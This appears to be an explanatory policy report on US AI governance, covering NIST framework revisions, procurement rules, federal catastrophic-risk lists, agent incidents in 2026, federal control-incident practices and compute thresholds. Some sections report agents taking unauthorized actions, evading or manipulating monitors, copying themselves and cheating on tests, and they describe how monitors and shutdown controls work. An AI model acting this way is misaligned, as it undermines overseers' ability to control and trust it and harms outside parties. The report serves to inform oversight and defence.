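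A broad revision would remove the information integrity risk itself, along with a lot of technical advice. NIST attached that label to dozens of suggested actions, many of them about recording where text or an image came from and whether anyone has altered it. One of its examples was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral and briefly made the stock market fall. A bank that wants its trading software to ignore such images needs a way to check their origin, whatever its views on content moderation.

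A broad deletion would work against another part of the Action Plan. According to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the plan calls malicious deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) a growing threat to individuals and the justice system. If someone submits a fake recording as evidence in a trial, the court needs the kind of authentication methods that the Profile recommends.

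NIST seems to have expected some of the later criticism about bias. It acknowledged in a footnote that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as harm, because that depends on the comparison they use. It therefore chose examples in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would be without it. Suppose a clinic replaces its human interpreter with a translation model that works well in Spanish but badly in a less common language. Patients who speak the less common language are now worse off than before, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of equal treatment.

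NIST also combined bias with *homogenization*, the tendency of models to produce output that is too uniform. The same section covers model collapse, a risk of training on AI-written text, and NIST suggests there that developers measure how much of their training data came from other models. Deleting the whole section because of its name would also remove this advice, which is useful to any AI company.

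The environmental section is plainly relevant to climate change, though it doesn't contain the word "climate". NIST cited an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. It also acknowledged that there was no agreed method for estimating these effects. It recommends estimating the energy and water a model uses and checking whether carbon offset programs work. A narrow revision could leave all of this in place, which may be a good reason to doubt that the White House wanted one.

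### Ideological bias in the models the government buys

The same part of the Action Plan includes a purchasing rule against "top-down ideological bias", so the White House treated another kind of bias as a defect. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes the White House's call for systems that reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

Trump made this binding on agencies the same day with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Akin Gump's summary, agencies may buy only large language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building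 partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of the ideology he wanted to keep out.

Trump's second principle, neutrality, depends on the developer's intention, while NIST's account of bias mostly doesn't. If a developer trains a model on news archives that come mainly from one side of politics, and the model picks up the slant, NIST's framework would treat that as bias. The neutrality principle apparently would not cover it, because the developer didn't choose the slant, although the truth-seeking principle might apply if some of the model's answers were false.

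An agency that wants to check for ideological bias will still need the methods NIST recommends for other kinds of bias. It might ask a model to write 100 short speeches praising Democratic politicians and 100 praising Republicans, with the requests otherwise alike, and count the refusals. If the model refuses 6 requests in the first set and 18 in the second, the agency has to decide whether the difference could be due to chance. A model that treated both parties the same would produce a gap that large in fewer than two tests out of a hundred.

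This is a fairness test of the kind MEASURE 2.11 calls for, with political parties in place of demographic groups. In the Profile, NIST suggests testing models with "counterfactual" prompts, which change one detail, such as a person's group, and keep the rest the same. If the administration had NIST remove its guidance on bias, agencies would have less help enforcing the administration's own order.

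On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for the order in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and give employees a way to report answers that violate them. They must also ask vendors for basic documents, including the rules on acceptable use and a *model card*, which briefly describes how the developer built and tested the model. The office gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures.

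Critics of the order have objected that no model can be neutral on every question. A model's answer on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, for example, depends on how much weight it gives to studies that economists dispute, and an official who dislikes the answer can call that weighting ideological. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor has violated the principles and not fixed the problem, the vendor has to pay the cost of taking the model out of use. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to avoid answers that might annoy the officials in charge.

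The official reply is in the order itself, where Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness for ideology. He also told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing the standing instructions they give a model, or the results of their evaluations, without handing over the model's parameters. This meets part of the objection, since an official can check whether a vendor has disclosed its instructions without deciding what is true about the minimum wage. But when an agency considers canceling a contract over a model's answers, an official does have to judge what is true, and the two principles give that official wide discretion.

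### The status of the revision

According to Akin Gump, White House officials expected to carry out the Action Plan within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest. NIST did not finish revising the framework by then. In June 2026, it stated on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it was revising version 1.0. On August 11, its online copy of the framework still carried a notice that a revised version was "in progress". NIST gave no publication date in either place.

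Some commercial websites refer to version 1.1 of the framework as though NIST had finished it. A March 2026 guide for companies is titled *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), but its text describes a revision still under way. A company that sees "version 1.1" advertised with training or software can check NIST's website for the document before paying to comply with it.

NIST has not explained the delay. The same plan has given it plenty of other work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) counts more than 25 recommended actions that name the agency. NIST has also continued to build on the framework, publishing a concept note in April 2026 for a new companion on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

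The new version number will give an early sign of how NIST has read the instruction. Under its 2023 rules, a minor revision would change the number to 1.1, and only a major one would change the first digit. Deleting the diversity phrase from two passages would clearly be minor, but removing one of the seven traits of trustworthy AI would be hard to call minor. NIST also promised to describe every change in a version table.

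NIST also committed to updating the framework through a process open to everyone with an interest, as it did with the first version. If it publishes a draft for comment, companies and civil rights groups can argue about particular sentences before they become final. Skipping the draft would be faster, but it would break that commitment and weaken Kratsios's argument that the changes make NIST less political.

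### Who would notice the change

A company that already uses the framework can keep testing for bias after NIST stops recommending such tests, because the framework is voluntary and NIST tells users that they may choose the entries that suit them. Copies of the 2023 version will remain available even if NIST removes it from its website. A revision would matter more to organizations that adopt the framework later, especially small ones without their own specialists. A ten-person firm that sells scheduling software to hospitals may work through the current tables and never learn that an earlier version had an entry on fairness.

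Such a change could have legal consequences under state law. The guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists Colorado and Texas among the states with "safe harbor" provisions, which give some legal protection to companies that follow NIST's framework. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, so companies there have a direct interest in whether the White House's instruction extends to that document. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, as passed in 2024, refers to the latest version of the AI RMF.

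Because both laws point to the newest version, NIST could change what they require without either legislature voting. Suppose an employer in Colorado uses a model that rejects too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The employer finds the problem, corrects it, and defends itself against a discrimination claim in part by showing that it followed NIST's framework. Under the 2023 version, that would normally include evidence that it had evaluated the model for bias. After a broad revision, it could make the same defense without having done that evaluation, though other duties in the Colorado law would still require it to assess the model.

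Both laws also accept other recognized frameworks, including international standards that the White House cannot edit. A company that sells in several countries may prefer one of those, particularly if its foreign customers ask for bias testing. A broad revision could therefore reduce the influence of NIST's framework abroad, which would conflict with the administration's aim of American dominance in AI standards.

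## Which catastrophic risks the federal documents kept and which they dropped

None of the three social topics that the White House wanted out of the NIST framework is a catastrophic risk of the kind that Carson or Futerman worries about. Officials dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control in other documents, some addressed to the military and the intelligence agencies. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks stayed on the federal list throughout. In June 2025 the Commerce Department left out AI systems acting on their own, a danger that Biden had told the same office to test for. Federal agencies returned to it in 2026 under a different name.

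### Biden's 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The fullest federal list of catastrophic AI risks is in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. A national security memorandum is a presidential directive, much like an executive order, to the officials responsible for defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. In this one, Biden told the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of the most advanced models before their release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate".

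Biden gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two models. Its staff were to check whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last item covers automated AI research only narrowly, since it includes AI that builds dangerous models but not AI that speeds up AI research in general.

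The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was to run classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks and finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

This memorandum remained formally in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term, until he rescinded it by number on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden had written it to carry out one section of Executive Order 14110, but Trump did not cancel it when he revoked that order in January 2025. When Lutnick published his list of tasks in June 2025, his department was still under a presidential instruction to test for system autonomy. Officials may have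 set parts of the memorandum aside earlier, during the review that Trump ordered in January 2025.

The new memorandum replaced the old one but deals mainly with military and intelligence use of AI, which Trump wanted to speed up. The public text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and gives the Commerce Department no task. Trump also called for a classified annex, which may cover more. Judging by the public documents, the center's testing for biological and chemical weapons has since been based on Lutnick's statement and the AI Action Plan, which carry less authority than a presidential directive.

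Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". That description fits the rules for the government's own systems, which must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It is less accurate for the testing of private models for weapons risks, where the memorandum removed an instruction without publicly replacing it.

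### The risks compared across the documents

In the table below, "named" means officials used the risk's name or a close synonym, and "implied" means they used a broader phrase that covers it. The last column combines a NIST briefing from March 2026, Trump's order and memorandum from June, and guidance on AI agents from October. A risk marked "absent" may still appear in classified documents.

| Risk | Before 2025 | June 2025 statement | Action Plan (July 2025) | 2026 documents |
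|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named: "biological and/or chemical weapons" | Named: "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Named: "chemical, biological" | Named: "chemical, and biological domains" |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named: "nuclear and radiological risks" | Absent | Named: "radiological, nuclear" | Implied: "national security domains" |
| Cyberattack | Named: "offensive cyber operations" | Named: "cybersecurity" | Named: "cyberattacks" | Named: "cyber" |
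| Loss of control | Named: "system autonomy" | Absent | Implied: "AI control systems" | Named: "SI control incident" |
| Automated AI research | Named, in part: "automate development and deployment of other models" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Failures in critical infrastructure | Named: "vulnerabilities potentially caused by AI systems" | Absent | Named: "if systems fail" | Named, mainly as a target of attack: "protect critical infrastructure" |
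| Theft of models | Named: "obtain and repurpose the fruits of AI innovation" | Implied: "improve the security of AI systems" | Named: "malicious cyber actors, insider threats" | Named: "malicious distillation attacks" |
| Structural risks, such as concentrated power | Implied: "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" | Absent | Implied, for jobs only: "displacement, and wage effects" | Implied: "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" |

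The June 2025 column has the most gaps, partly because Lutnick was describing one office and the other documents cover many. The nuclear gap is the easiest to explain, because Biden had also kept nuclear risk out of the institute's unclassified tests and the Energy Department was to lead that work. The Commerce Department was also describing unclassified tests when it gave its three examples. The Action Plan covers the whole government, so its longer list of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (CBRNE) does not contradict the June statement.

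In its March briefing, NIST (2026) again listed the center's own fields as "cyber, chemical, and biological". It also listed the Energy Department as a member of a taskforce on national security testing that the center leads. This suggests that the Energy Department kept responsibility for testing models for nuclear risks, though membership alone doesn't show that it is still doing so.

The omission of system autonomy is harder to explain. Lutnick's examples are the first three items on Biden's list for the same office, in the same order, without the fourth, autonomy. Biden had not assigned autonomy to another agency, as he had with nuclear risk, and Lutnick did not say who would test for it now. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as," so the center could still continue that work. But seven weeks later Kratsios publicly complained about tests for existential risk, so employees would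 have had little encouragement to build new tests of whether models evade oversight.

Automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, is the clearest example of a risk that officials dropped. Biden's memorandum covered only part of the subject, and none of the later documents in the table covers even that part.

Officials still worry about theft, but they now describe it differently. Biden was concerned about spies, hackers and foreign investors getting hold of what he called critical technical artifacts, which would make a powerful system much cheaper to copy. Trump's memorandum adds distillation, in which a competitor asks a model very many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires no break-in, so even a company with excellent computer security can lose much of what it spent on training. NIST told its advisers in March that guidelines against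 distillation were on the way.

The risk of concentrated power appears only indirectly in the documents. Biden warned that misused AI could undermine democratic institutions. Trump, concerned about the power of suppliers, ordered agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that soldiers depend on. He also barred national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Someone worried about concentrated power might object that the rule on suppliers removes a private check on the government. A supporter of the rule could reply that an elected government should decide how its army operates, and that a company's executives have no mandate to do so. The two sides disagree about who should control AI, but both assume that it is under someone's control.

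Cyberattacks received the most attention in 2026. Trump's June 2 order requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models the order covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release. A model with mediocre hacking ability that could help a novice grow a pathogen would apparently not qualify for this process. The center could still test that model if it had an agreement with the developer.

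### Weapons testing and DNA orders in the Action Plan

The White House wrote in the Action Plan that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and gave cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons as examples. This is a forecast, so it doesn't fit the narrowest reading of "demonstrable", which covers only harm that has already happened. The White House also gave a strategic reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, adversaries will probably soon have any dangerous abilities that testers find in an American model.

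According to the text AGORA reproduces, the center should lead these tests with developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. Federal agencies should also recruit leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date.

The plan's most concrete measure against biological weapons concerns the sale of DNA. Laboratories can order DNA online by sending the sequence they need to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. Someone trying to recreate a dangerous virus could order its genes the same way. Before shipping, companies that screen their orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.

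The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers and DNA-making equipment with robust screening. It wanted the government to enforce this and not rely on "voluntary attestation", in which a supplier declares that it screens. This was unusual because the White House mostly preferred voluntary measures in the plan. Trump's officials also went further on enforcement than Biden's memorandum, which had asked agencies to support the development of screening algorithms.

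They also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. If a buyer splits an order among four companies, each may see only a piece that looks harmless, and a company that turns a customer away may never learn that a competitor accepted him.

Screening has an advantage over testing chatbots because it works whichever model advised the buyer, including a foreign model or one that anybody can download and modify. It would also stop a buyer who used no AI. The main weakness of the White House's proposal is that it applies only to institutions with federal research money, although a supplier that has to screen its university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, including privately funded buyers.

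### Research on control and plans for failures

The Action Plan doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control, but its research program on unpredictable models covers three subjects that people worried about such an escape also want studied. The first is interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal processes why it produced a given answer. The second is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. The third, "AI control systems", is the most relevant here, but the White House did not define it. Safety researchers usually use the phrase for safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it. An official could also use it for ordinary tools that direct a machine.

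The program's stated purpose is reliable use in defense, but the research could still help with the larger danger of a system escaping control, since a general also has good reason to prevent that. The purpose does affect which problems researchers tackle first, though. Suppose one team wants to stop a drone from mistaking buses for trucks, and another wants to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Both teams study unpredictability, but a program manager who must show that the armed forces can use the results will probably fund the first team sooner.

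Trump's 2026 memorandum comes closer to covering the larger danger. He ordered national security agencies to prioritize research on controllability, which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system that resisted correction for any reason would not meet that definition. He also required *steerability*, the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. AI safety researchers would call much of that work alignment.

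The Action Plan's section on incident response also covers failures without an attacker. The White House wanted the government to be ready to keep damage to essential services small "if systems fail". It made three main recommendations. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response teams' standards, methods and equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, was to add AI to its incident-handling instructions. Several departments were to encourage the sharing of information about weaknesses in AI systems.

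NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, almost ten months after the plan. In its slides, NIST proposed two lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on "AI Misuse and Malfunction Incident Response". More than 400 people took part. They found that the usual methods work poorly on agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A technician can often contain a virus by disconnecting the infected laptop, but an agent may hold passwords for a dozen connected services, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it. An agent may also behave differently when investigators try to reproduce what it did.

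### The agent incidents of 2026

Several companies faced this problem within months. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party. These figures come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The author thinks the true number is probably over 80, but this is a personal tally, and the author's company works in this field.

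The outsiders included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and the website of Australia's public health insurance system. Fifteen systems, one of them at a security company, installed a malicious software package.

The incidents did not all have the same cause, and some are poor evidence that a system was pursuing its own aims. Anthropic blamed its cases mainly on operational failures and the software around the models. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left machines that should have been isolated connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company because its operator said the company was simulated has done roughly what it was told. Because the operator's mistake caused the harm, the case is closer to an accident than to loss of control.

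Outsiders also learned of some incidents only months after they happened. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May.

### The practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such events, intended for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA said the practices were particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies that deploy finished agents may also use the practices.

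The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", using SI to mean AI, as the White House had just ordered. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent causes one by taking significant uninstructed actions that undermine human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it may be the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An event that nearly becomes a control incident counts as a near miss.

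"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page to email out a confidential file, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. If the agent gets stuck on a task and uses a password it was never meant to have, it may have caused a control incident. This is close to engineers' old distinction between security and safety.

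The practices fall into five phases, illustrated here by a developer who gives an agent 40 hours to look for weaknesses in a copy of a company's network.

Before the run, the developer gives the agent access only to what the task requires and uses machines that it can discard afterwards. It lets the agent contact only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. It pays special attention to any way the agent could copy its own model or run a copy unmonitored. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so one barrier is not enough. The run starts only if senior managers accept the risk.

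To detect when an agent goes out of bounds, staff define what it may do and then watch its reasoning, its outputs, the machine it runs on and its network traffic. They also plant canaries, such as a fake password that the agent has no legitimate reason to use. The agent must not be able to reach the monitoring system or its logs. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the agent's text might manipulate it, so the developer has to test the monitor against such attacks.

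If the agent uses the fake password, the developer's system stops the run automatically and pauses similar agents. Staff cancel any credentials the agent obtained and keep the model, the logs and records of any actions that safeguards blocked. They check the main facts themselves and with AI models from a different family, presumably because a closely related model might share the same fault.

To recover, the developer rebuilds the test environment from verified copies and confirms that the monitors and the shutdown mechanism work. It can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the developer must also avoid penalizing the model only when a monitor catches it, because the model may learn to avoid the monitor and continue the behavior.

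The developer notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through. After meeting its legal reporting duties, the developer can choose to tell the center and the NSA what happened and why the agent did it. It also shares details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The practices aren't binding, but *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could affect lawsuits, insurance and contracts. Voluntary reporting looks weak given the delays of 72 and 84 days, because the agencies can't punish a company for a late or partial report unless another law already requires reporting. A Senate bill would set a 72-hour deadline, but only for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

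The Mitiga co-founder correctly objects that the practices were not written for the organizations the agents harmed, which weren't training or testing agents. But it makes sense to start with developers, because they are in the best position to stop an agent before it gets out. It is harder to answer the more technical objection that the agencies list the model, the surrounding software, the machine and the network as things to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to get into other services. The victim's records of those accounts may be the best evidence of what the agent did, since the agent couldn't have edited them.

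### How loss of control returned, and how late

The October practices cover much of what researchers mean by loss of control. Standard examples in that literature include an agent that copies its own model, deceives its monitor, or learns during training to hide its behavior. On this evidence, federal agencies dropped the subject only temporarily. They left it out of the June 2025 statement, touched on it in the Action Plan's research program, and returned to it under the word "control".

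The new version is narrower than the earlier concern. Biden's 2023 order had included "evasion of human control" in its legal definition of the most powerful models, regardless of how developers were using them. The October practices mainly cover training and testing, and every phase after detection works only if the operator can still shut the agent down. They offer little help against a system that has spread to computers its operator can't reach. They also leave open how a developer could train a model that wouldn't try to escape.

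The timing only partly supports critics who feared that an office told to study demonstrable risks would wait for a disaster. Federal work on agents that misbehave without an attacker began before the companies' disclosures in July 2026. By March, NIST had published research on how agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that at the end of April, the NSA, CISA and agencies from four allied countries listed "behavior risks" among the dangers of agents. The agencies also advised organizations to assume that such systems "may behave unexpectedly" (quoted by TinyFish). The May workshop and Trump's June memorandum also came before the disclosures.

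Most of this early work concerned behavior that testers could already produce in a laboratory, which is consistent with "demonstrable" meaning "reproducible in a test".

The agencies published the detailed advice late, nearly two years after Biden's memorandum, almost 15 months after the Action Plan and about three months after the first disclosures. Some of the advice was basic, such as checking whether test machines can reach the internet. That check might have prevented the cases that Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding, but developers didn't need a federal document to tell them to do it, and a voluntary one might not have changed what they did. The delay probably did more harm to incident reporting, because companies had no common definition of an incident and no agreed place to report one.

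Late preparation may also do more harm for loss of control than for other dangers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated whether governments could use particular powers in time during different kinds of AI crisis. Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies without special preparation, but they were much less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 powers rated had no substitute, so lacking just one could make the whole response fail. The researchers treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice.

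They also point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older set of American emergency plans involved terrorism, which biased the resulting list of needs toward terrorism. A federal AI list whose three examples all usually involve an attacker could similarly bias what agencies prepare for.

NIST has started to correct this. In a November 2026 report on the May workshop, it said it would update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks involving AI. NIST is considering a second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, but has not committed to it.

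## What happened to the category of dual-use foundation models

Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the most powerful general-purpose AI systems a legal name, "dual-use foundation model", and required companies building one to report to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the term's legal force and the reporting requirement. Parts of the idea have since returned in two state laws, an executive order and several bills, mostly under the name "frontier model". In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote practices for developers of highly capable agents, but no federal law specifies which systems qualify.

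### The definition and the duty to report

Biden's definition is in section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It has five parts:

1. The developer trained the model on broad data, such as a large part of the public web, and not just on chest X-rays or chess games.
2. The model "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word, without people labeling each example.
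3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Most of these are also called weights.
4. People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Biden gave three examples of the fifth part of the definition. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

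The words "could be easily modified" covered models whose safeguards can be removed. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone with a copy of the model can often undo that training cheaply. Biden added that a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards, so a chatbot that refuses every question about nerve gas would still qualify if it had the knowledge to answer them.

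Developers can't know whether a model meets the fifth part of the definition until they have trained and tested it. Biden therefore based the reporting rule in section 4.2 on a number that developers know in advance, the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Those models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them.

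A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the training from attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself.

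Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second within one data center. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, but chips in real training runs work well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic. From these reports, officials would have learned who was able to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, even if the owner had not announced plans to do so.

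### A worked example

Engineers estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

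6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same figure, which is 38 percent of Biden's threshold. Meta could have used two and a half times as much compute without having to report, although its model was among the most capable that anyone could download at the time.

Later models exceeded the threshold. The developers of GPT-4 and the two Grok models did not publish their computing figures, so those below are rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is calculated with the formula. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

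| Model | Release | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Grok 3 came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order. If these estimates are right, the general threshold may not have covered any model the public could use while the duty was in force. The duty also applied to planned and ongoing training, so the threshold still had a use.

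### Why compute is a rough measure of danger

Training compute is a poor measure of what a model learned. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 22 times the biological threshold. But its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing a pathogen. Training on those genomes might have produced a more dangerous model with the same number of operations.

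A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these improvements halve the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. If the trend held for three years, or four and a half halvings, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from October 2023 with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. Developers can also improve performance without adding much training compute by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a model spend longer on each problem after its release.

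The threshold also covers harmless models. A company might use 10^26 operations to train a model that writes advertising copy in 200 languages but has no unusual skill in biology or hacking.

The best defense of a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter. A company has to budget for its chips months before training begins, so it can't easily claim to have crossed the threshold by surprise. Officials can also apply the number without deciding whether a model is dangerous. The test is crude, but Biden had asked only for reports from companies above the threshold. The case for using compute would be much weaker if crossing it had meant a ban.

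### The five instruments after January 2025

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. A year earlier, the White House had announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to collect such reports. A later president could use the same act to order the department to resume collecting them.

The Commerce Department had also tried to make the reporting duty more permanent. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) for comment in September 2024. It proposed adding the duty to the regulations under which the bureau already surveys American industry. Companies would have reported every quarter on training they planned for the next six months. The proposal never became binding.

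The proposal formally outlasted Biden's order. A year later, the rule's title still appeared in Export Compliance Daily's coverage of the bureau's regulatory agenda, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). An agenda entry is weak evidence of a plan, because agencies also list rules they have postponed indefinitely. No final rule is known to have followed, so it is safest to say that the department left the proposal unfinished.

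In July 2024, NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), and in January 2025, days before Trump took office, it published a second draft. NIST advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The second draft added detailed advice on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The public could comment until March 15, 2025, but NIST is not known to have issued a final version, and the draft did not need to be revoked because it was voluntary.

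Losing both the reporting duty and the testing guidance mattered more than losing either one. Biden had wanted NIST to describe sound tests and companies to report their results on them, so that officials could compare models. If each company picks its own test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, a model may get a reassuring result only because the test was easy.

A fourth document was a July 2024 report on open model weights, which Biden had ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and change the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor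 the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

The report was finished and was not binding, so the revocation did not cancel it. The White House kept half of its advice and gave the other half less attention. The AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, encourages open models because they are valuable to startups and academic research and might become global standards. It leaves the decision to release weights "fundamentally up to the developer". The White House assigned the NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, and the center to test powerful systems for national security risks.

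The fifth instrument would have restricted exports of closed models' weights. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited sales of advanced chips. The rule also created an export category for model weights, 4E091, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The category covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and companies would have needed a license to send those weights to many countries.

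AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes the rule's compute threshold as adjustable. If someone published an open model more powerful than a given closed one, the closed model's weights would no longer need a license, since foreigners could download something better. This partly addressed the problem of a fixed threshold becoming outdated.

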